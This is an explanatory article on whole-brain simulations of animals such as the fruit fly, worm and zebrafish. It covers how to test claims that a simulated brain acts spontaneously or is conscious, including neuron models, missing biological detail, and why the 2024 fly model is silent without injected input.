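# Spontaneous behaviour and consciousness in whole-brain simulations: how to test the claims

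## What a whole-brain simulation is, and what "spontaneous" can mean

A whole-brain simulation is a computer model that covers an entire brain, at whatever level of detail. Researchers have built such models for the fruit fly and, very coarsely, for the human brain. Some groups have also joined smaller model circuits to simulated bodies that walk, swim or crawl. Researchers usually give a whole-brain model a stimulus and record its output. Whether it could also act without a stimulus is a harder question, which the virtual fly from the company Eon Systems has made topical. An observer who sees a simulated animal start moving by itself has to rule out a script, a stream of random numbers and a separately trained controller before attributing the movement to the simulated brain. Many people who ask about spontaneous action also want to know whether the simulated animal is conscious, which requires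 different evidence.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other neurons push that voltage up or down. In most neurons, a large enough push sets off a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse about a millisecond long. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts where it passes signals to other neurons. There it makes the cell release a chemical that raises the receiving neuron's voltage (an excitatory synapse) or lowers it (an inhibitory one).

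There are exceptions. Gap junctions let current flow directly between cells, without a chemical signal. Only a few neurons in the worm *C. elegans* seem to spike, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Many of the others vary their voltage smoothly. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change the responses of many cells at once, often for a long time.

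A connectome is a map of the neurons of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell through the images, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The finished map shows which cells are connected and by how many synapses, but little or nothing about how strongly a synapse acts, which receptors it has or how readily a cell fires. Modellers have to take these properties from other experiments or guess them.

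### Kinds of model neuron

Neural mass models, among the coarsest whole-brain models, use a small set of equations to calculate the average activity of all the cells in each region. simZFish, a simulated larval zebrafish that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses a similar method. Each unit represents the average firing rate of a group of neurons, and the units steer a seven-segment body through simulated water. The simulated fish uses only vision to hold its position in a current, as does a robot the team built on the same design. Because the model doesn't represent individual neurons, researchers can't use it to check whether a particular neuron fired at the right moment.

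Many large simulations that do have individual cells use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit, a resistor and a capacitor, with one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

V is the voltage across the membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input. I(t) is the input current, the sum of what arrives through the synapses and what the modeller injects. R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current can move the voltage. The time constant τ (tau) equals resistance times capacitance, and a larger τ means a slower leak. When V reaches a threshold, V_th, the neuron sends a spike to its targets and V drops to a reset value, V_reset. Modellers often add a pause of a few milliseconds before the cell can respond again.

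Suppose the resting and reset voltages are −60 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds, with no pause after a spike. If a steady current makes R I 9 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −51 millivolts, which is below the threshold, so the cell never fires. If R I is 12 millivolts, the cell fires every 20 × ln(12/2) ≈ 36 milliseconds, or about 28 times a second. With no current, V stays at −60 millivolts.

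A network of these neurons stays silent if they all start at rest and receive no input. So if it seems to fire spontaneously, either someone has supplied a current (or set the resting voltage above the threshold, which amounts to the same thing), or the effect of an earlier stimulus is still circulating through the connections.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is attractive because it needs little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for recovery after a spike, which lets a neuron fire in bursts. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the separate sodium, potassium and leak currents that produce a real spike, which takes from several hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

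All of these can treat the cell as a single point. A multicompartment neuron divides it into many short pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so the effect of an input depends on where on the cell it lands. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of *C. elegans*, has 136 multicompartment neurons, with pieces under two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. The Blue Brain Project built 4.2 million multicompartment neurons to represent part of the rat's cortex. It had no connectome, so its software placed synapses where the branches of two model cells came close together, then pruned them to match measured densities. The fly model described below has simple cells, but its wiring is measured rather than statistical, so it is not obvious which of the two models is "more detailed".

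### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, using definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causal dynamics behind those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

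Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. Similarly, many mechanisms could make a simulated fly walk convincingly on film, and most of them are nothing like a fly's brain.

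In the looser and more common usage, a whole-brain simulation is any computer model that covers a whole brain, and an emulation is a simulation that also gets the causes right at a stated level. The looser usage is useful because nobody knows in advance whether a given model will qualify as an emulation. The stated level matters because a model could reproduce every spike exactly and still contain no dopamine.

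The survey also sets a minimum standard, which it calls a minimal brain emulation. According to the website edition's summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*), the model must include approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent different cell types, use point neurons or more detailed neuron models, and run on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

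Even the definition of "whole brain" varies. The survey itself sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while its website edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 127,400 neurons. Estimates for the adult fly's brain run from 130,000 to 140,000, so the model covers between 91% and 98% of the neurons, which meets the survey's threshold but may not meet the website edition's.

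### Four claims that headlines run together

"The simulated animal acted on its own" can mean at least four things:

- The neurons fire unprompted. This is spontaneous activity: firing that no current stimulus caused.
- The body moves unprompted. This is spontaneous behaviour: a movement, or a change of movement, that no change in the surroundings triggered.
- The simulated brain selects the action. This is autonomous behaviour: the brain's own state and dynamics settle what the body does, and no script or separately trained controller does it instead.
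- The system has experiences. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness: there is something it is like to be the system.

Suppose a laboratory simulates a beetle's brain and leaves it running in a dark, empty virtual room. At first the brain has no body, so nothing moves. Its neurons still fire unprompted, because the programmers have given each one a small random current.

Next the programmers attach a body with a ready-made walking program. Whenever total firing passes a certain level, the program makes the body take a few steps and picks left or right with its own random number generator. The beetle now wanders the room unprompted, but its brain has not selected anything. If the programmers shuffled all the connections and kept the total firing the same, the wandering would look no different.

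So they remove the program and connect the beetle's motor neurons to its legs. Two groups of neurons in the brain inhibit each other, and the beetle turns towards the side of whichever group suppresses the other. Now the brain selects the action, but a few dozen equations are enough to simulate this kind of selection, and hardly anyone would conclude from it that the beetle has experiences. People dispute whether a complete and faithful simulated brain would be different.

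The implications don't hold in reverse either. A fly that dodges a shadow selects an action in response to a stimulus, so its behaviour is autonomous but not spontaneous. A dreaming person has experiences while lying still. Evidence for one of the four claims therefore supports only that claim.

### How far the field has got

The table shows the state of research on five animals, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues found it in 2025. "Recording" means a recording that distinguishes single neurons.

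| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording | Example of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, with about ten datasets from separate worms | about half of the neurons | 136 multicompartment neurons with a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | images of the whole brain, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain | rate-based circuit with a simulated body |
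| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | roughly the upper third of the brain | about 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, mostly without proofreading | up to 1 million neurons of the cortex | about 52,000 detailed neurons of visual cortex |
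| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons proofread | about 100 neurons with one probe | 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with estimated wiring |

The main news since then is that a journal published the map of the male fly's central nervous system on 3 September 2026, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported. The survey had already counted it as a preprint. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* presents the map as the first complete wiring of the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal. That description seems to leave out the male worm, whose connectome appeared in 2019. The new map does cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly, as Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* stresses.

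This is a real gain for studying behaviour because the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, holds the neurons that drive the legs and wings. The 2024 model is based on a female brain without a cord, so anyone who wants that model to walk has to invent a substitute for the cord. Live Science also reports that larval zebrafish are among the next targets for mapping.

Recording neural activity lags well behind. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow and films them, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many cells. The zebrafish comes closest because its larvae are transparent. One dataset covers about 70,000 neurons of a single fish for two hours, at roughly one frame a second. A faster technique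 that tracks voltage directly has reached about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames a second, also in one fish. In the fly, air-filled tubes throughout the brain scatter the light. The worm bends and twists as it crawls, which makes its cells hard to follow. The best worm recordings cover half the neurons when the animal is held still and under a third when it moves freely, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

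So we have no full record of what any animal's living brain does when left alone, and we can only partly compare a simulation's unprompted activity with the real thing. The fly model isn't yet well suited even to that. Shiu and colleagues set every neuron's baseline firing to zero, and Zanichelli and colleagues still listed a whole-brain model with all neurons active at their natural resting levels among the gaps in fly research.

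The human simulation is the least informative entry in the table, although it looks the most impressive. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed. Schons points out that the wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and that the neurons had an average of 600 synapses each, five to ten times too few. The team tuned the model against brain scans until its output correlated with them at 0.75 across the cortex. A good fit after that much tuning is weak evidence that the wiring is right. As *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says, the main obstacle is no longer computing power but a lack of experimental data.

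### The order in which to examine a claimed case

If somebody presents a simulated animal that seems to act by itself, the order of the checks matters, because a failure on an early check can explain away a success on a later one.

1. Establish what is in the model: which neurons, whose wiring, what kind of cell, and what the modellers left out.
2. Find the source of the activity. Turn off the background input, the random or constant current that stands in for missing parts of the animal, and see whether the firing persists.
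3. Compare the unprompted activity with recordings from the living animal, as far as these exist.
4. Trace the movement back through the brain-body interface, the rules or trained network that turn firing into motion, and find out where the choice of action happens. Shuffling the connections is a good test here.
5. Only now study the behaviour itself, in surroundings that don't change, and ask whether its timing and variety resemble the animal's. A random number generator can produce a lifelike stroll, so good statistics prove little until the source of the activity and the link to the body are clear.
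6. Take up consciousness last, first through what the competing theories imply for this particular system, then through measurements of its activity, and finally through anything it reports about itself.

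## How much biological detail is enough

No simulated brain has yet settled by example whether such a system can act unprompted, so the case that one could rests on an argument:

1. Animals act spontaneously because of the dynamics of their nervous systems, operating in a body.
2. A computer can calculate those dynamics closely enough.
3. So a model that captures those dynamics, joined to a suitable body, would act spontaneously too.

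The conclusion is only about behaviour. The section on theories of consciousness covers whether the material of a brain matters for experience. "Closely enough" is hard to define, because a model can include every neuron and still leave out a great deal of biology.

### Testing the premises

The lobster's stomach provides a small, well-studied case for the first premise. A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. No outside signal has to trigger each burst. One cell and two others electrically connected to it act together as a pacemaker, and the rest follow. A walking animal is far more complicated. Its hunger, posture and hormones all affect what its brain does, which is why the premise mentions a body.

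Some acts that look spontaneous may well be delayed responses to something the observer missed. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a model with the right dynamics would produce those responses too. Anyone who rejects the premise outright would have to believe that something non-physical starts the movement. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum attacks the hopes people attach to whole-brain emulation in *Everything and More* (2022), but even he grants physicalism for the sake of argument. He also considers the need for a body a small obstacle, since simulating senses, limbs and surroundings should be easier than copying a brain.

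To support the second premise, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, appeal to the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a physical process can. They point out that the thesis, even if true, wouldn't show that the computation is feasible. They also need only the weaker claim that any uncomputable processes in the brain make no relevant difference to behaviour.

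Sandberg and Bostrom say that the feasibility of whole-brain emulation depends on scale separation. Sometimes the large, slow parts of a system are insensitive to the details of the small, fast parts, so a model can replace those details with a summary. For example, physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, but they can't do the same for turbulent fluids. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, and they concede that emulation would be infeasible without one. An experiment they cite gives some reason to worry, because stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

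In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that because a brain is a signal processor, a copy only has to reproduce the few physical quantities that carry signals and the way each part turns its inputs into outputs. He cites the 200,000 people with artificial ears as evidence. I think this supports the principle for one component but not for a whole brain. An artificial ear passes its signals to an intact nervous system, and engineers knew roughly what signals to send. For most neurons, nobody has yet worked out which quantities matter.

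A movement is a pattern of motor commands over time, and a computer can produce the actual commands. They can drive a virtual body or a real robot, as the simulated zebrafish circuit in the previous section does. The old objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet therefore doesn't apply to the final step, and if both premises hold, the conclusion about behaviour follows.

### Mandelbaum's objections

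Mandelbaum's first objection is that a connectome isn't enough. It leaves out electrical connections, neuromodulators and hormones, which plainly affect psychology. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or excitement, probably without changing any wiring. He concludes that defenders of emulation face a dilemma. If they accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which the specific machinery of neurons is essential to experience, then a computer copy may not be conscious. If they say instead that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, then the copy needs much more data than advocates have suggested.

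Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that this objection is not new. He says that every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years has considered how much structure inside the neuron a copy would need, and that almost everyone expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient. The 2008 roadmap supports him, as most of its contributors expected to need more than wiring. So the second half of the dilemma implies that emulation will be harder and come later, but does not show that it is impossible. The first half is about experience and does not affect the argument about behaviour.

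The second objection concerns unprompted action. Mandelbaum suggests that desiring something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If a copy lacks the feelings, it may also lack desires and motivation, and uploads without motivation "will not do anything on their own". Many theories also hold that a system can't have beliefs unless it has desires for them to interact with. An upload with neither could still compute, but nobody would know how to direct it.

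Hanson answers that an emulation has, by definition, the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so an employer could train and pay it like anyone else without needing to know whether its motives are "real". A commenter on Hanson's post objects that this is a straw man, because Mandelbaum is discussing a copy of the connectome alone, which would behave differently from the original. Mandelbaum does imagine a duplicate that is "a sickly sloth" while the original bursts with energy.

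The two sides seem to be discussing different machines. Hanson is right about a copy that behaves identically, but only because he defines it that way, and we can't use his definition to tell whether a particular model qualifies. Mandelbaum is probably right that a connectome-only copy would have abnormal drives, but his evidence is the missing chemistry, and the claim about feelings adds little to it. His conclusion also depends on a strong sense of "do anything". He has in mind uploads that work on intellectual problems, which may require motivation. But a lobster's pyloric circuit keeps its rhythm going without motives, and a simulated fly might not need any to set off across an empty dish.

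### The eleven levels of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted these levels of detail from a scale that John Fiala proposed at the workshop behind the roadmap. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the row above it and adds something. The last column is a rough judgement, not theirs, of what each level contributes to unprompted activity.

| Level | What the model represents | Bearing on unprompted activity |
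|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | information processing at a high level, as in classic AI | only what a programmer writes in |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | one functional module per region, and the links between regions | switches between region-wide states |
| 3. Analog network population | average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | rhythms, and competition between groups |
| 4. Spiking neural network | spikes, firing properties and changing synapses | spike timing, and pacemaker cells imitated by a rule |
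| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states | pacemaking that arises from the channels |
| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment | changes of state through chemistry |
| 7. Proteome | protein concentrations and gene expression | slow changes, including lasting effects of learning |
| 8. States of protein complexes | how proteins fit together | nothing specific established |
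| 9. Distribution of complexes | where these complexes sit, and the cell's internal geometry | nothing specific established |
| 10. Single molecules | positions and random behaviour of molecules | a physical source for the cell's noise |
| 11. Quantum | quantum interactions in and between molecules | nothing specific established |

The 2024 fly model is a simple level 4 model because its cells differ only in their connections. BAAIWorm reaches into level 5 because it includes ion channels and multicompartment neurons. Computing demands rise steeply towards the bottom of the table. Models near the top need less data, but modellers have to understand much more about what each region does.

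In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to need levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. These were guesses about the human brain, made by a handful of people in 2007, so they are weak evidence for the fly.

The roadmap's success criteria are more useful here. A "functional brain emulation" has to produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation has to produce the species' full range of behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation must also resemble one particular brain more than any other. Demonstrating unprompted walking in a generic fly requires something between the first two, so the modeller doesn't have to preserve any one fly's memories.

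Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later said that the report wasn't really a roadmap. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), he said that it dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and did not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown component turns inputs into outputs. He considers that problem fundamental to any question about levels. His criticism is fair, since a level 5 model full of guessed channel properties may match the animal less closely than a level 4 model fitted to recordings.

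### What a wiring diagram leaves out

For unprompted action, the most serious omission is probably the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. Their mix determines how a cell behaves without input. In the models of the lobster circuit, the pacemaker bursts without any input, one follower cell fires steadily by itself, and another is silent until a burst of inhibition ends, then fires indefinitely. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with its threshold above its resting voltage can do none of these things.

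A follow-up on the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, compared the importance of channels and synapses. The researchers built 100 versions of the circuit, all with a normal rhythm, each with 27 channel strengths and seven synapse strengths. They then randomly changed either the channel strengths or the synapse strengths by up to 100% and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 versions, it survived more often when they changed the synapses. Other networks still need testing, according to the journal's assessment. A three-cell rhythm generator is also a special case. Still, this circuit was more sensitive to changes in channel strengths, which a connectome doesn't show.

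Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, matter because they let cells fire together. They synchronise the lobster's pacemaker group, for example. Mandelbaum's claim that connectomes omit them is too broad, because the worm's connectome includes many. But fly models have lacked them, and a later section describes pathways that failed in an untrained model of the fly connectome because a gap junction was missing.

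Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off, change its frequency or turn a steadily firing cell into a bursting one. According to work that Mandelbaum cites, they act on every neuron and synapse in the worm. They are a strong candidate for what makes an animal restless at one time and still at another. A model without them might move spontaneously but would probably stay in a single behavioural state.

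Hormones such as testosterone, which predicts aggression, work more slowly and often come from outside the brain. A model can perhaps treat hormone levels as fixed when simulating a few minutes of behaviour, but not when simulating a day.

Plasticity, the change of synapses with use, is essential for learning, and over long runs it will alter which actions the animal tends to choose. A simulation could probably produce a short bout of unprompted walking without it. The role of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is harder to judge. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists them among many mechanisms implicated in neural computation and plasticity, including second messengers, gene regulation and the random opening of ion channels. Nobody yet knows which of these mechanisms a simulation of a walking fly could leave out.

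### How far wiring determines activity

These omissions can determine whether a neuron fires at all. Suppose a steady current pushes the voltage of the model neuron from the previous section towards −51 millivolts. The neuron never fires if its threshold is −50 millivolts, but if the threshold is −52, it fires every 20 × ln(9/1) ≈ 44 milliseconds, or about 23 times a second. Two cells with these different thresholds could have identical connections, and no electron microscope image would reveal the difference.

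Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined the same problem in the lobster circuit. Their model had three neurons, representing the pacemaker group and two kinds of follower, and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six versions of the third, which gives 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse took one of five or six strengths, from absent to overwhelming. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

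About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst lengths and gaps, to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to stay weak in nearly every case.

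This result is partly good news for modellers, because a copy doesn't need every parameter right to produce the right behaviour. But nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so the parameters have to suit one another. Prinz and colleagues also showed that, with one fixed set of synapse strengths, changing only the cells gave a normal rhythm in one case, irregular bursts in another and the wrong order in a third, while in a fourth two of the three cells fell silent. Even a perfect wiring diagram with perfect synapse strengths would therefore not be enough to determine which of these behaviours the circuit produces.

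The worm provides the best test in a real nervous system. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated single neurons with light, one every 30 seconds, and filmed the calcium signals of the others. They used 113 worms, held still but awake, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical criterion, 1,310 pairs (6%) counted as functionally connected, meaning that a signal reliably got from one neuron to the other by some route. Many of the remaining 94% were inconclusive rather than shown to be unconnected.

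The team then built a simulation from the connectome, with synapse signs estimated from gene expression, and used it to predict the same responses. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero across all pairs, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Next, the team fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

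Part of the reason is that some signals don't travel through the wiring. Neurons also release peptides and other chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, sometimes acting in under a second. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the anatomy predicted signal flow somewhat better, though still badly. The measured atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. The genetic changes needed for the experiment also made the worms less active than normal, so the exact numbers may not apply to a normal worm crawling freely.

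I think wiring does matter, at least in the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) gave a network the measured connections but random cell and synapse properties. It correctly predicted whether cell types prefer light or dark, but poorly predicted which direction of motion they respond to. Training the network on a visual task fixed this. A trained network given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, did badly. So their model needed both the detailed wiring and a way to set the missing parameters.

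Recordings of neural activity could also supply what the wiring diagram leaves out. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem theoretically in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises such work as showing that a fixed wiring diagram is compatible with many different dynamics, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can single out the right one. This is encouraging, because nobody can record a whole fly brain. The worm suggests a limit, though. If signals also travel outside the synapses, the recordings have to reveal missing connections as well as missing settings.

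Fitting a model to responses may not be enough to produce unprompted action either. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulated worm circuit that, without a stimulus, settles at a fixed point, where its activity stops changing. The neurons for forward movement end up more active than those for reversing, so the model would favour crawling forwards and never spontaneously reverse unless someone added noise or another input.

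### Why a faithful copy would not repeat the original's future

Suppose all the missing parameters were known. A copy would still not do exactly what the original animal does next, because brains are probably chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small difference in the starting state grows roughly exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

δ₀ is the initial difference, δ(t) is the difference after time t, and λ (lambda) is the rate of growth. The time until the difference reaches some size Δ is therefore about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). The logarithm is bad news for prediction. If differences grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds, a scan a thousand times more accurate gives only 300 milliseconds more of correct forecast. Rounding errors in the computer have the same effect as errors in the scan.

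Under a strict definition, a simulation's outputs must stay within a fixed tolerance of the original brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a simulated brain probably can't meet that standard. They suggest a softer one, which requires the simulation's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulation would then behave in a way that the original brain could have behaved.

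The same fly put in the same empty dish twice will take two different walks, but how often it stops, how long it walks for and how sharply it turns will be similar. A faithful copy should match the distributions of these measures, which is the standard we already apply to animals. Researchers should compare many runs of the model with many recordings of real flies, because a close match between one run and one recording proves very little.

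Matching statistics is less demanding than matching every spike, but it isn't easy. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, point out that a model can get the behaviour of the population right without reproducing the exact course of each neuron's activity, and that a model with detailed individual trajectories can still get the population wrong. They also warn that agreement at the large scale doesn't identify a unique cause at the small scale. To narrow down the cause, researchers have to intervene, for example by silencing a group of neurons in both the fly and the model and checking whether the distributions shift in the same way.

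### A definition tied to a behaviour

There is no agreed answer to how good a simulated brain has to be. Jeffrey Brown, who works on mapping brain circuits at MIT, makes this point in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Linssen and Koene argue that a physical system has no single correct level of description, and they propose to define fidelity by performance on a set of functional tests. That seems the right approach, and for spontaneous behaviour it can be fairly specific. A model is sufficiently detailed for a named behaviour, in named conditions, if:

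- its behaviour has the same statistics as the animal's, within the range by which real animals differ from one another;
- interventions that change the behaviour in the animal, such as silencing a cell type or blocking a neuromodulator, change it similarly in the model;
- adding the next layer of biological detail makes no difference larger than that natural range.

The last condition requires researchers to test scale separation instead of assuming it. For example, a worm on a featureless plate occasionally reverses. Researchers would measure the intervals between reversals in many worms and check that the model's intervals fall within the same range. They would then silence the neurons linked to backward movement in both the worms and the model, and compare the intervals again. Finally, they would add peptide signalling to the model. If the intervals changed markedly, the version without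 peptides was not detailed enough for spontaneous reversals, even if it accurately predicted the worm's response to a touch on the nose.

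## Finding out what keeps the simulated neurons active

A simulated worm that responds correctly to a touch on the nose may still do nothing between touches. If its neurons do keep firing between touches, the cause could be the wiring, the properties of individual cells, or a line of code that adds random numbers to every voltage, and the activity can look identical on a screen in all three cases.

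### Five sources of unprompted firing

Many modellers inject background input, usually as a Poisson process, in which pulses arrive at random moments but at a fixed average rate. Some instead add a small random current to each cell at every time step. Either way, the modeller supplies the input, and a random number generator determines its timing. The input stands in for signals from missing senses or brain regions, but it reproduces only the amount of those signals, not their content.

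A constant depolarising current moves a cell's voltage towards its threshold by a fixed amount. If the current is large enough, the cell fires regularly, as in the earlier example, where a steady 12 millivolts produced about 28 spikes a second. A smaller current makes the cell easier for other cells to trigger. The modeller supplies this drive too. It can represent something real, such as the salts in the surrounding fluid or a neuromodulator that keeps cells excitable, but then the modeller should justify its size with a measurement.

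Pacemaker cells, such as those that drive the lobster's pyloric rhythm, fire without input because of their ion channels. In a typical pacemaker cell, a slow inward current raises the voltage to threshold, the cell fires, other currents bring the voltage back down, and the cycle repeats. A simulated rhythm counts as the brain's own if it results from modelled channels with measured properties, but not if a programmer set the cell to fire every 1.5 seconds.

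Spontaneous transmitter release is harder to classify as brain activity or injected background. Real synapses occasionally release a packet of transmitter when no spike has arrived, which slightly shifts the receiving cell's voltage. A simulation has to imitate this process with random numbers, so in the code it can look just like injected background. Unlike injected background, real releases happen at synapses. In a good model, they occur at measured rates, have the sign and strength of the synapse involved, and have more effect on cells with more synapses.

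Finally, neurons can keep one another active. Suppose each spike causes m further spikes, on average, a few milliseconds later. After n rounds, 100 spikes have become 100 × mⁿ. If m is 0.9, about 12 are left after 20 rounds, and if m is 1.1, there are about 670. Steady activity at a moderate rate therefore needs something that keeps bringing m back towards 1. Inhibitory neurons can do this, because they fire more when the excitatory cells do. Each cell then receives excitation and inhibition that nearly cancel, and it fires at irregular moments when excitation briefly exceeds inhibition, even if the model contains no random numbers. This activity can be attributed to the brain's wiring to the extent that the connections and their strengths come from measurements. Often the modeller has tuned the balance until the network's activity stopped growing out of control, so the activity is partly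 a result of the tuning. Recurrent excitation also needs another source to produce the first spike.

### Why the 2024 fly model is silent

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose neurons have no background input, steady current, pacemaker channels or spontaneous release. That leaves only recurrent excitation to keep the neurons active, and nothing in the model provides the first spike needed to start it.

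Each cell rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage must rise by 7 millivolts. The strength of each synapse, 0.275 millivolts, is the model's one free parameter. The team chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would bring a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate.

Dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests that 26 simultaneous synaptic events are enough for a spike. That is far too low, because the 0.275 millivolts don't go straight into the voltage. They go into a second variable, g, which then pulls the voltage up while fading away itself:

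dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, T is the membrane's time constant (20 milliseconds) and τ is the synapse's (5 milliseconds). If N excitatory events reach a resting cell at once, g jumps to 0.275N, and solving the equations gives

v(t) − V_rest = (0.275N / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9.2 milliseconds, having risen by only 0.0433N millivolts, because g has mostly faded by then. Setting this equal to 7 gives N ≈ 161.6, so one spike takes 162 near-simultaneous events. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, who reused these parameters in a larger fly model, likewise put the number at roughly 160 synapses.

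A single spike can supply all 162 events if the neuron makes 162 synapses onto the same target. Such connections exist but are unusual, as most have fewer than 100 synapses. If the input is steady rather than simultaneous, g has to average 7 millivolts, which takes about 5,100 excitatory events a second. For example, 51 synapses from neurons that each fire 100 times a second would just about bring a cell to threshold.

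The baseline is zero because the right-hand sides of both equations are zero when v equals V_rest and g is zero. Neither equation has a random term, so v and g stay at these values without a stimulus.

Adding spontaneous transmitter release probably wouldn't make this model active either. The connectome has about 50 million synapses, or roughly 390 per modelled neuron. Even if all 390 were excitatory and each released a packet once a second, the average depolarisation with the model's settings would be 390 × 0.005 × 0.275 ≈ 0.54 millivolts, less than a tenth of the 7 needed. Real packets may have a larger effect than the model's uniform synapses allow.

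To get any activity, the team sent Poisson pulses to chosen neurons, such as those that taste sugar. In the version by Minnick and colleagues, each pulse raises the voltage by 68.75 millivolts, nearly ten times the rise needed for a spike, so the random number generator determines when the stimulated neurons fire. Only the firing further downstream depends on the wiring. Even the strongest sugar stimulus Shiu and colleagues used produced a response in only 455 neurons.

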